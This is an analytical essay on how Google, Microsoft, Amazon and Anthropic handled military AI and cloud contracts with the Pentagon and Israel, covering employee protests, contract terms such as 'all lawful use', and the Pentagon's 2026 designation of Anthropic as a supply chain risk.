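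Turner spent those months trying to stop a deal without binding limits. Turner says senior managers kept answering that the leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign for "all lawful use". Turner wrote them a memo arguing that the leadership would. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract limits and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate them, but Turner never received an evaluation. This account comes only from Turner, who left in anger and allows that there may have been a legitimate complication. But it is a detailed example of an employee raising a concern through company channels and getting almost no substantive response.

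On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses on a classified network "may occur without our knowledge", so refusing was the only way to be sure that Google had no part in them, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). They also warned that AI systems "do make mistakes".

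Google signed the same day. Neither side has published the agreement, and most of the public information about its terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises that report. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It also says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also agreed that, when the government asks, it will help adjust its safety filters, the software that makes a model decline certain requests.

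Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, argues that "should not be used for" has no legal force. In his view, the phrase records that Google would dislike such a use, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. If these readings are right, Google has still voiced a concern to the Pentagon by putting it in the contract, but only weakly, because the wording restricts nobody.

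The wording may also be weaker than what Google first asked for. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), again citing The Information, says that Google's proposal included conditions similar to Anthropic's. It is unclear whether Google asked for an enforceable ban or offered the softer language from the start. If it asked for a ban, it gave it up in the weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would be a sign of pressure on contract terms.

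Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management replied to staff with a short memo saying Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the signing, and that many colleagues still did not know of the deal a week later. The closest Google came to telling them was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 at night from a group on the messaging app Signal. Sofia Liguori, then an engineer at DeepMind, said the company had encouraged staff to trust its leadership.

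Google told the press that it had amended an existing contract, and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It also said it remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google therefore publicly raised the same two dangers as Anthropic, but agreed to give up any means of preventing them.

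Google's staff went further. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that Google was supplying general-purpose models that nobody had trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons, and that this carried "huge risks". Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Andreas Kirsch, the researcher who resigned in October, argued that current models are "not robust enough" for military uses. Google replied to Bloomberg and the BBC about oversight and review procedures but did not address robustness. Kirsch may be wrong, but if Google disagrees with him, it could say so and publish its tests.

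The letter gathered about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, and changed nothing. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, thinks layoffs have weakened staff across the industry. She also says Google learned from 2018 to "crack down on internal communication" by closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. She had left by then or was about to, so she probably knows some of this second-hand. Google did not shut down debate completely, however. Turner's February message urging colleagues to "stand strong with Anthropic" stayed up in a DeepMind discussion channel and drew more than 125 heart reactions. Turner then used the reactions as a list of people to approach privately, because Google discouraged open organising in the channel.

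### The drone-swarm contest

A day after the letter, Bloomberg reported that Google had quietly withdrawn from a separate military project, a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for software that would let a commander steer a swarm of drones by voice. The software would turn a spoken "left" into digital instructions, and later stages of the contest were to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was withdrawing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

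Google told the government that it withdrew because of a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg saw refer to an internal ethics review before the decision. When Bloomberg asked about it, a spokesperson did not address the review and said that Google had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could concentrate on projects where its models work best. That wording is odd, because Google had already submitted a successful bid when it withdrew. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of the Bloomberg article, gives the full statement.

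Google's own statement all but confirms that it withdrew, but its motive is not established. The company may have been short of engineers, and the ethics review may have preceded the decision without causing it. If the review was decisive, a leading AI developer concluded that it should not help build this system, then told the buyer that it was short of resources without voicing its concerns. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies that stayed in, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, would have learned from Google what was wrong with the project. Outsiders know of the withdrawal only because people with access to the records talked to a reporter.

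Anthropic had entered the same contest and was not selected. Amodei has reservations about putting language models into fully autonomous weapons, but the company judged that its proposal stayed within its limits and would help test the technology. The two companies' public statements would have suggested the opposite of what they did. Google was unwilling to work on the swarm even though it had dropped its public objection a year before, while Anthropic was willing despite being the developer best known for objecting to autonomous weapons.

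Turner takes the episode as a sign that Google's ethics review sometimes has real power, but also explains why it could not constrain the classified agreement in the same way. Reviewers can examine the purpose of a drone-swarm contest, but an agreement for any lawful purpose gives them no specific use to object to, and the Pentagon has no duty to tell them afterwards what it did.

### Critics, the buyer and the other explanations

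Fear of critics explains much of Google's record. Managers voiced it in 2017, and it fits how Google handled the April agreement, which it never announced to its own staff. The anonymous researcher thought that management had watched the "blowback" against OpenAI two months earlier and was hoping that people had moved on. If so, the hope was reasonable, because Google's terms drew less public debate than OpenAI's, even though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, called them "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. OpenAI had published part of its contract and explained itself at length. Timing explains part of the difference, since OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, when public attention was high. A company deciding how much to disclose might still conclude that saying less is safer.

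But fear of critics doesn't easily explain Google's silence about the drone swarm. Hundreds of its researchers would have been delighted to hear that an ethics review had stopped a weapons project. Google did have some internal embarrassment to avoid, because an announcement would have meant admitting that it had entered the contest, and some employees who had worked on the proposal were disappointed to lose it. The more obvious risk was offending the Pentagon. By late February the press was describing Google as close to a classified deal, and a public statement that the Pentagon's drone project had failed Google's ethics review could have soured the negotiations. Citing "resourcing" avoided that risk. This is an inference from the circumstances, and ordinary commercial tact would produce the same behaviour without any fear of punishment. Google withdrew about two weeks before news broke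 of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so it could not yet have been frightened by Anthropic's exclusion.

Google says it has come to think democracies need its help. This explanation deserves more credit than critics give it, since the 2025 revision came before any threat and the company has been consistent since. A sincere change of mind would explain why Google now accepts military work, including terms it would have turned down in 2018, but not why it kept a new agreement from its own engineers. A company that works "proudly" with the military has little reason for such secrecy, and classification can't have required it, because the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and other AI companies within days, as AFP reported in *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

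Competition mattered in both periods. Black described the Maven bidding as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" that included Amazon, and Google still gave up the work when its staff objected. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, which made a refusal look futile. The larger change since 2018 was in the possible consequences of refusing. Leaving Maven meant giving up revenue. In 2026 the one developer that refused had been designated a supply chain risk, and Turner's memo to managers had listed other ways Google was vulnerable, including through its government contracts and antitrust cases. Turner guesses that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason so many senior people did nothing.

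The two pressures also reinforce each other. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the protests. Google employees had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and a former official said this added to the worry that Google might "bow out again". If that is accurate, Pentagon officials were holding employees' speech against Google, which gave its management a commercial reason to want quieter employees without any official having to ask. Google still got the work and signed about six weeks later.

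## Google, Amazon and Microsoft: the Israeli defence contracts

Google accepted Israel's demand for nearly unrestricted use of its technology five years before it agreed to a similar one from the Pentagon. In April 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to Israel's public sector and military (Orbach, *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*, 2021). Cloud services are storage and computing power that a customer rents in the supplier's data centres, along with ready-made AI tools for jobs such as transcribing speech or recognising faces. Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid but sold similar services to the Israeli military under separate contracts.

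All three companies had roughly the same military customer when the war in Gaza began in October 2023, and all faced accusations that their technology was helping to harm Palestinian civilians. Microsoft publicly cut off part of its service in September 2025, but Google and Amazon have announced no restrictions.

### The terms of Project Nimbus

Israel publicly stated the main condition in 2021, when reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, whether the companies could shut down their services. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," Ganz replied. He added that the companies could not deny service to particular government bodies either, Data Center Dynamics reported.

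Israel also replaced the companies' usual terms of service. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a 63-page overview from the Israeli government's contracting portal, under which only the "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The Finance Ministry keeps those terms confidential. Another document, which covers outside companies' software sold through Nimbus, rules out restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules".

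In October 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the documents, Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The ministry's analysis was that Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials had worried that the companies might cut Israel off because of a foreign court ruling or demands from employees or shareholders.

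The Nimbus contract is stricter than the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, which leaves a supplier free to stop selling when the contract ends. According to an internal Google document, Israel can extend Nimbus for up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

The contract also has a disclosure term, but it concerns court orders, not safety. According to the leaked documents, if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount is the country's telephone code followed by zeros, so 3,900 shekels would indicate Italy (+39). If the order forbids even that signal, the company must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with US law.

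Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations under binding orders, and Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". Neither Google nor Amazon answered when asked whether it had ever used the payment code. Google declined to discuss which of Israel's demands it had accepted and repeated that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the overview on the government's portal.

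The reported terms prevent a supplier from acting on concerns about what the Israeli military does, but none stops it from voicing them publicly.

### What Google wrote privately and said publicly

Before it bid for Project Nimbus, Google worried about how Israel might use its services. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report that the company's cloud executives received in January 2021. The report warned that Israel might use Google's services for "the facilitation of human rights violations", including in the West Bank, and that this could damage Google's reputation. It also warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what the customer was doing. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools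 from the Israeli military. In 2022, The Intercept had reported that the Ministry of Defense could use Google Cloud's full set of AI tools.

Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, told executives in December 2020 that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally.

Google has long maintained publicly that Nimbus is not meant for secret work or for military tasks connected with weapons or spying, The Intercept noted. At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked how the company kept the work consistent with its AI principles, which then still ruled out weapons. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered that everything on its public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy and terms of service. But a second internal report, written after Google won the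 bid, described that policy as mostly aimed at things like illegal images and computer viruses, with little to do with human rights abuses. The report therefore rated the risk of Israel violating the policy as relatively low.

These documents are unusually good evidence that a company kept a concern about a military customer from the public, but poor evidence that it did so out of fear of the customer. The executives were weighing damage to Google's reputation against a large sale, and they knew the terms before they bid. Later documents point to competition. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that a Google employee pressed colleagues after October 2023 to give the Israeli Defense Ministry more access to AI, and warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon.

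The internal reports also describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from Israel that they could not share with the rest of Google. If one of them learned of a dangerous use, the managers who could make a public statement might never hear about it.

### The April 2024 dismissals

Google employees had objected to Nimbus from the beginning. In May 2021, more than 250 of them asked the company to end contracts with institutions that support violations of Palestinian rights, including the Israeli military. Two months later Boaz Maoz, the head of Google Cloud in Israel, said the company would fulfil the contract "in its entirety even if there are Google employees that oppose working with Israel", as Orbach reported in *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (2021).

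On 16 April 2024, dozens of employees held hours-long sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 employees that week and more than 20 others the following Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google fired at least 20 additional workers after last week’s Gaza protest* (2024). No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign that organised the sit-ins, put the total at more than 50. Google confirmed the second round of dismissals but gave no number.

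The campaign said Google had dismissed some people who were merely near the protest, but Google said every one of them had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity". It told Fortune (2024) that a small number of employees had physically impeded colleagues' work. Pichai wrote that the company was "a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Claims Journal (2024) reported that about 50 workers asked the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, to get them their jobs back. They described the protest as peaceful and connected to their working conditions.

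The dismissals alone don't show that Google punished staff for their opinions, since an employer can dismiss people for occupying an office and still listen to those who raise the same objection by email. But other accounts suggest that email didn't work either. Mohammad Khatami, who circulated an internal petition against Nimbus after October 2023, said that Google would delete questions about the contract or close the email chains, and that human resources reprimanded him (TRT World's *Project Nimbus*). A former employee in Zurich told Swiss public radio and television that the company "deflected the conversation" whenever staff raised the issue, according to Swissinfo's *Google’s business dealings with Israel*. Both are critics of Google, and the second is anonymous. But Google reportedly also ignored more than 100 employees, including managers and members of its human rights group, who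 asked by email for a review of Nimbus in mid-2024.

### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

Microsoft first answered its critics publicly in a statement of 15 May 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said that Israel's Ministry of Defense was bound by Microsoft's ordinary terms of service. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own machines, or the ministry's work on clouds that other companies run.

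On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since 2022. According to The Decoder's summary of the claims, *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the unit had its own "customised and segregated area" of Azure, and the system recorded millions of mobile calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft says nobody told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, what kind of data the unit meant to store.

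Nine days later Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. In the message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that the reviewers had never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They had read Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. These supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources "had information we could not access".

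Microsoft's announcement was narrower than some headlines. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance and was making sure that its services were not used that way, but he did not say that Israel had carried out such surveillance. The ministry remained a customer, and the company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Even so, Microsoft publicly raised a concern about a military customer and withheld something the customer wanted.

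The May review missed all this, even though some Microsoft engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, appeared to understand what it was for. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, published by IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, concludes that the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". If so, Microsoft's reassuring statement in May was due more to ignorance at headquarters than to fear of the Israeli government.

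The head of Microsoft's Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that he left after an internal investigation into whether his office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. That month EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking the company to publish its findings.

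In June Microsoft confirmed the September findings in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* and promised closer checks before national security contracts, a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, and more guidance for staff. It also described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel, and that nobody examined the stored data.

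IPJC (2026) objected in a shareholder proposal that the Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, had found the misuse. In December 2025, shareholders had voted down a proposal on the same subject, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

### Microsoft's own protesters

Microsoft dismissed protesting employees while the Covington review was under way. Reuters reported in late August 2025 that the company had fired four. Two had joined a sit-in at Smith's office at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and the other two had taken part in protest encampments there. Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies and said the demonstrations had created safety concerns.

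The protesters wanted Microsoft to end its work for the Israeli military. About four weeks after firing them, the company did a small part of what they had asked, and Smith opened the announcement by telling staff that he knew many of them cared about the subject. Microsoft was evidently willing to speak against a customer's use of its product, but it would not let employees take over an office to demand that. A company's treatment of protesters is therefore not a reliable measure of its own readiness to speak, and its speaking out does not show that staff can safely do the same.

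The dismissals may still have made other employees more careful. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against employees who use the new anonymous channel, but their reports go to its own managers, and someone who had seen the first review fail might reasonably prefer to go to a journalist.

### Why Microsoft acted and the others did not

The contracts explain most of the difference in what the companies did. Microsoft's standard terms applied to the ministry, so the company could disable a service if the ministry broke them. Google and Amazon had given up that right and would have faced penalties for trying. The data's location may also have mattered. Microsoft held the data in the Netherlands and Ireland, where European law could apply, and Globes reported that the company was worried about legal and regulatory risks in Europe. According to Google's internal report, Nimbus was under Israel's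 exclusive jurisdiction.

The contracts do less to explain why Google and Amazon have said so little, since the restrictions they reportedly accepted do not include a ban on criticism. The companies may be quiet for legal reasons. Experts told The Intercept that Google's liability for abuses could depend on whether it "knew or should have known" about them. If a supplier says publicly that a customer is misusing its product, then keeps supplying it because the contract requires it to, the statement helps a plaintiff show that the supplier knew. This explanation is an inference, and nobody at either company has given it as a reason. If it is right, a clause that only forbids a company from refusing service can also discourage it from voicing concerns.

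Microsoft also faced a more precise accusation. The Guardian named a unit, a platform and a country, so the reviewers knew which records to check. For a long time, critics of Nimbus had less detail about how the military had used the contract than about what it allowed.

The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to use the company's facial recognition service, Rekognition. The department had told Amazon that it planned a facial recognition project, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*. Amazon replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent.

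Microsoft had not looked at its customer's files either, but it got its evidence from invoices, emails and messages. Amazon must have similar records. A lack of visibility also does not explain what Amazon did with the information the department reportedly volunteered. Biometric Update asked Amazon whether it had reviewed the military's use of Rekognition and received no response before publication.

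The case against Amazon is weaker in some ways. The findings do not establish that anyone broke Amazon's policies, and Hindustan Times' *Israeli army uploaded over 3 million photos to Amazon's cloud platform* notes that Israel was reportedly using the software partly to find the 251 hostages Hamas had taken.

Staff pressure does not explain well why the companies responded differently. Google had the larger sit-ins and dismissed far more people, but did not change the contract. At Amazon, 1,700 employees petitioned the chief executive in December 2023 to cancel all contracts with the Israeli military. Protest probably helped make Microsoft take the subject seriously, since its May statement began with employees' concerns. However, Microsoft cut off the services only after the press reported the facts.

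The financial stakes are harder to judge because none of the companies publishes what it earns from the Israeli military. If Google and Amazon split the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract evenly over its first seven years, each would receive about $86 million a year. Google estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, but that included sales to banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva. The Guardian put Microsoft's engineering support for Israeli military intelligence during the war at about $10 million. Microsoft was therefore probably risking less money, and it kept the rest of the business by disabling only some services. For companies of this size, even the Nimbus revenue looks less important than the penalties for breaking the contract.

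Microsoft has since lost some work, but no government is known to have punished it. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, citing Globes, reported in May 2026 that the Defense Ministry would probably renew important Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. This is an ordinary commercial loss, and it is hard to say how much of it is a response to Microsoft's public statement, because a customer whose service has been disabled has to move its data anyway. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

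Israel had less need to pressure Google and Amazon because they had already accepted the ban on suspending service. That was reportedly part of the reason Israel chose them over Microsoft in 2021. A government that selects suppliers this way can end up with companies that rarely object, even if none of them fears it. Globes reported that by the spring of 2026 some of the Israeli military's cloud systems had already moved to Amazon and Google.

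## Anthropic and the Pentagon: from private negotiation to exclusion

Israel settled what its suppliers could restrict before it signed with Google and Amazon, whereas the Pentagon bought Claude with Anthropic's restrictions attached and later tried to remove them. Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from two lawsuits Anthropic filed in March 2026. Judge Lin decided the California case on documents and sworn declarations, without a trial, so none of the people involved has testified in open court.

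### Claude under two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, at first through a partnership between Anthropic and Palantir, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Claude Gov can analyse documents marked Top Secret, for example, while the commercial models may refuse to work on classified material.

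Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for these customers too, but always kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which no person makes the decision to kill. The Pentagon seems to have been content with this at first. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the company's other lawsuit, quotes officials who called Claude "far and away the best" model. Anthropic chose those quotes, but the government did not dispute in the California case that its feedback had been positive.

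### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic says this demand came in September. The company agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not those two. Amodei and Michael argued about them by email and exchanged draft contract terms from 4 December to 4 March, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

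Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because, Amodei told Michael, Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had asked for, and so break privacy law by accident. He also considered surveillance law weak. Federal agencies can, for instance, buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read such records themselves, the volume limited what the government could learn, but a model can go through them all.

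Better models might eventually remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen the second objection to surveillance, because it concerns what a capable model could do within the law. Anthropic also gave a reason that was not about safety in the narrow sense, saying that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Amodei presented all this as technical advice. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed guardrails were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

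Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which ruled out a compromise that would have let Claude act alone only in defence. Amodei complained that one Pentagon draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

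In public, the Pentagon argued mainly about authority, and a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael took the same view. Fortune (2026) reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said unrestricted lawful use would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", but did not explain what lawful use would include.

The Pentagon also had a practical worry about losing access to Anthropic's technology. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, relays Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how indispensable the company had become and saw that risk. A military that depends heavily on one model has good reason to dislike a clause whose meaning the supplier might dispute during a war.

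None of these replies is a denial that Claude makes mistakes. The better answer to the reliability objection is that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, so officers could find out for themselves that a model was unfit for a weapon and leave it out. That answer is less reassuring because Hegseth's January memorandum listed testing among the places to look for "blockers".

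### Did Anthropic ask to approve operations?

Michael later wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If true, this would be much more serious than two contractual limits, because an approval role would let Anthropic stop an operation.

In a sworn declaration, Michael traced the claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of the two restrictions. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what seems to be the same conversation, in which Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him. In March, Michael wrote on X that 15 witnesses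 had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception in such a case.

Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, swore that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". Google accepted almost the same words in its agreement that April. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the two restrictions.

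The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggests. A supplier that forbids a use but says it might make an exception in an emergency probably thinks it is being flexible, while an officer with missiles in the air hears that he must first call a company in San Francisco. Anthropic and Michael could both be telling the truth, because Anthropic could want no part in operational decisions and still have one in the rare case where the military wanted a forbidden use. Both sides needed an emergency clause that defined the exceptions in advance, so that nobody had to call the company.

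### A question about one operation

Michael also complained in the memorandum that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He wrote that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted that use.

His declaration gives a more limited account, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The government's records do not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality, Claude's ability to do the task or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before any penalty that the company did not object to it.

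This small incident matters for deterrence because a developer that knew Michael had treated the executive's question as evidence of hostility might stop asking. The executive had asked privately and was not refusing anything. A supplier whose model reaches the military through another company can often learn what the model is doing only by asking that company.

### How the argument became public

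By January, both sides had taken the argument outside the negotiations. News reports in January and February, citing "people familiar with the matter", described both positions and quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In a January essay that also covered many other dangers of AI, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies. He discussed the subject again in a New York Times interview on 12 February.

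Neither negotiator enjoyed the attention. Both men discussed the "noise" in their emails, and Amodei objected to what "senior administration officials" were saying in public. The correspondence still stayed polite. On 15 February Amodei thanked Michael for a message and suggested that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language, as reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Reporters' sources were anonymous, so it is unclear which side leaked more. Michael later complained that Anthropic was using the talks for publicity, but he left out the Pentagon's own part in publicising them.

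### The ultimatum of 24 February

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". A person familiar with the meeting described its tone as cordial, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. But Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

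If Anthropic did not, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. As an alternative, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and officials have mostly used it to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day.

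Amodei called the Pentagon's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one was based on Anthropic being a security risk and the other on Claude being essential to national security. He was right about the logic, but the threats worked together as pressure, because a company that refused would lose either its government business or the restrictions it wanted to keep.

Hegseth tied both threats to the contract term. Nothing in Heck's account of the meeting, as the court relates it, suggests that Hegseth also told Anthropic to stop talking to the press.

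Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and that it could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. In the same statement, he explained why two military uses were unsafe or wrong, and publicised the government's threats in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. By then the Pentagon was publicly calling him a liar with a "God complex", according to Fortune (2026).

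### The directives of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He warned that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

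A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He mocked "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has had followers among Anthropic's staff. He accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

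Taken literally, that last sentence went far beyond military systems. Lin gave the example of a company that could no longer be a defence contractor because it used Claude to run its customer service chatbot. On 24 March a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the court that he knew of no authority the Pentagon had to stop contractors from using Claude on other work, according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*. By then, contractors had faced the order in the defence secretary's name for nearly four weeks.

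Civilian agencies acted on the president's post immediately. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that Friday. The State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered staff to remove Claude from an internal site. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. None of these agencies selects military targets, and there is no sign that any of them objected to Anthropic's two restrictions.

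### Designated and "very close"

Over the next week the Pentagon punished Anthropic and negotiated with it at the same time.

| Date | Penalties | Talks and publicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | Amodei writes an angry memo to staff |
| 2 March | Michael completes a four-page risk assessment that calls Anthropic a "hostile party" | The two sides are still exchanging contract language |
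| 3 March | Hegseth signs formal designations under both Section 3252 and FASCSA | Anthropic sends new wording that evening |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the two letters | Michael emails that "we are very close here"; The Information publishes Amodei's memo |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | Talks are breaking down |

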